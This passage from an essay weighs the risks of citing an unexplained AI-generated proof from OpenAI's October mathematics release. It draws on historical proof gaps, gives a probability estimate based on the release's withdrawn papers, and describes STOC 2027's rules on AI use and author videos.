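| October theorem | 2026 | Not yet | Nobody publicly known |

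The precedents support black-box use in general. They support it less well for the October theorem, because its last column is different.

### When there is no author to ask

When a proof turns out to have a gap, its author can tell others what still holds and try to repair the rest, as Andrew Wiles did with Fermat's Last Theorem. Wiles announced a proof in June 1993, and questions from Nicholas Katz, one of the referees, exposed a serious gap. That December Wiles told colleagues that his reduction of the problem to a certain calculation was correct but that the calculation was unfinished, so they knew which parts they could still use. He closed the gap in 1994 with Richard Taylor, who later became Kim's doctoral adviser, and number theorists have adapted their method many times since.

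With the October proof, a referee has nobody like Wiles to question, but readers can become experts. Dana Moshkovitz, who had needed AI help to read the release's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, went on to study it with GPT-6 Astra and several colleagues, including Subhash Khot, who had formulated the conjecture. Aaronson says in *Podcast about the Topic* that she probably now understands the proof as well as anyone does. She gave two talks on it at the Simons Institute and planned a two-hour lecture in Austin for 4 November, four weeks after the release. Aaronson is her husband and not a neutral judge, but her audiences could ask difficult questions. Anyone who wants to use that theorem now has somebody to ask. Someone could become an expert on the Hodge proof too, though it draws on more separate areas.

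If a step fails, someone also has to work out which parts of the proof still hold. Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four-colour theorem in 1879, and mathematicians accepted it for more than a decade, as Quanta Magazine (2023) recounts. Percy Heawood then found a mistake in it, but he understood the argument well enough to save part of it and prove that five colours are always enough. Appel and Haken also used Kempe's main ideas in their proof of the four-colour theorem.

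OpenAI did some of this work for the papers it withdrew in October, since each came with an explanation of the gap, as 金融界 reports. The explanations help people who used those papers, but they don't show whether a weaker theorem would still be true. If the continuity step in the October proof failed, someone who understood the proof might be able to show that it still works for certain CM fields. Without such a person, anyone using the theorem would have to go back to the cases known before October.

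Someone who uses the theorem as a black box also gives up the method of its proof. This may not matter for Kim's purposes, since a proof can remove a technical difficulty without being adaptable. It would matter to someone who wanted to prove the Hodge conjecture for abelian varieties without complex multiplication. The theorem doesn't cover those varieties, but the technique of varying the complex structure while the ball stays fixed might apply to them. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI maths release*, mathematicians who advise OpenAI used the phrase "the beginning, not the completion" when commenting on the release, which seems right for anyone who wants more than the theorem's statement.

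### A rough estimate of the risk

One can use the known errors in the October release to estimate the risk of building on several of its papers. If each paper has the same probability *p* of a problem, and the problems are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* papers is affected is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

OpenAI withdrew or revised 17 of the 722 papers in the release. If a result depends on ten of the papers, the estimated chance that at least one of them was withdrawn or revised is 1 − (1 − 17/722)¹⁰, or about 21 per cent. The estimated chance that at least one was withdrawn is about 4 per cent.

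| Probability of a problem in each paper | 1 paper | 5 papers | 10 papers | 20 papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawn, 3 in 722 | 0.4% | 2% | 4% | 8% |
| Withdrawn or revised, 17 in 722 | 2.4% | 11% | 21% | 38% |
| Invented for comparison, 1 in 20 | 5% | 23% | 40% | 64% |

The better denominator is 722, the number of papers, because OpenAI withdrew and revised papers, not problems. Leech and colleagues mention the same withdrawals and repairs next to the figure of 372, which is the number of problems. Dividing by 372 would raise the estimates for ten papers to 37 and 8 per cent.

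The estimate is still crude. It leaves out undiscovered mistakes, and the last row of the table shows how quickly the risk would grow if they were common. On the other hand, the 14 revisions include changes as small as a corrected citation. A black-box user can ignore even a major repair to a proof if the statement stays the same. But OpenAI also corrected some statements, and those changes could invalidate a result that relied on the old wording.

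The risk also depends on which papers one uses. None of the three withdrawn papers had Lean code. About 58 per cent of the problems had no complete Lean proof. If the same is true of the papers, the three withdrawals came from about 420 papers without a complete Lean proof, and the chance that at least one of ten such papers would be withdrawn is about 7 per cent.

Errors are also not independent, since one mistake led to all three withdrawals. Suppose that ten papers rely on the same construction, so that either all of them hold or all of them fail. The chance that at least one fails is then 0.4 per cent, the same as for a single paper, rather than the 4 per cent for ten independent papers. The expected number of failed papers is about 0.04 in both cases, but when the papers share a construction, any failure affects all ten.

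Someone in Kim's position may rely on a single paper. The average for the release is a poor guide to that paper, because OpenAI obtained the October proof outside its usual procedure, and the proof has no Lean version and is probably harder to check than most. If Kim used the theorem in five projects, a fatal gap in the proof would affect all five.

### Ways to limit the risk

The simplest precaution is to state one's result conditionally. An author could write, "Assume the Hodge conjecture for CM abelian varieties", and add a remark that OpenAI's October paper gives a proof. The author's theorem, like Milne's 1999 theorem, would then be correct even if that proof turned out to be wrong.

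Readers and hiring committees tend to value conditional theorems less than unconditional ones. Even with a conditional statement, an author can still waste time on a project that is interesting only if the assumption is true. This risk is fairly small for the October theorem, because the theorem would probably be true even if its proof failed, and a later proof would make the author's result unconditional again.

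It also helps to assume as little as possible. Some applications may need only powers of CM fourfolds, or abelian varieties of dimension at most five, for which Markman's work is enough. An author who needs only those cases doesn't have to cite the October proof. If the full theorem is necessary, the author should say which version of the paper they used. OpenAI's rules for revisions and citations should make this easier.

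Waiting for a formal check would address the doubt about correctness, but nobody has publicly promised to do one for the October proof, and a postdoctoral researcher has only a few years to produce results. Even if the proof were formally verified, nobody could yet explain the argument, and there would be no clear method to apply to other problems.

Some mathematicians want nothing to do with the release. The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026) rejects the claim that the papers advance the subject and urges mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. 金融界 describes the association as an independent group of professional mathematicians. The statement asks for a vision of science centred on human understanding, but it doesn't say whether one may cite the theorems. Someone who refused to cite the October proof could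 still assume its theorem, although many readers would wonder why the references omitted the paper that claims to prove it.

### The STOC 2027 rules

Theoretical computer scientists have gone further than most in writing rules about understanding. According to *Explaining the New Policies*, from the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), one of their leading conferences, AI tools have made it much easier to write papers that solve important problems without understanding the problem, the area or the reasons for studying it. The committee worried about talks by authors who could not answer basic questions about their own papers. It also worried about the number of submissions, which had been about 800 in each of the two previous years and was expected to reach between 1,200 and 1,600 for 2027. STOC's public list has 1,665 submissions.

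The committee responded with several rules, which it calls experiments. All listed authors must be human and take full responsibility for the paper, and nobody may appear on more than five submissions. Authors may use AI, but must disclose any substantial use.

Each paper also needs a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which at least one author appears and explains the work. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* ask for the main results, the ideas behind the proofs, and how the authors overcame the main difficulties. AI tools may help with the slides, but an author has to give the talk. The video can't be used to correct an error or supply a missing proof. Reviewers don't have to watch it, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone. A paper without a video counts as withdrawn.

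In terms of the four grades of understanding, an author has to see the plan and know something about why it works. The video ensures that each paper has at least one person whom others can question, which the October proof lacks. It doesn't test whether a proof is correct, since a fluent speaker could give a good talk about a false theorem. Under these rules, OpenAI's model could not be listed as an author of the October proof, and a person could submit it only by taking responsibility for it and explaining it on camera.

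The rules require much less of people who use somebody else's theorem. If the rules applied to number theory, Kim could explain on video a new argument that uses the October theorem, and cite the theorem without explaining its proof. But the STOC call for papers also requires proofs that let readers fully verify the main claims. A strict reviewer could reasonably ask whether citing the October paper meets that requirement before any specialist has vouched for the paper.
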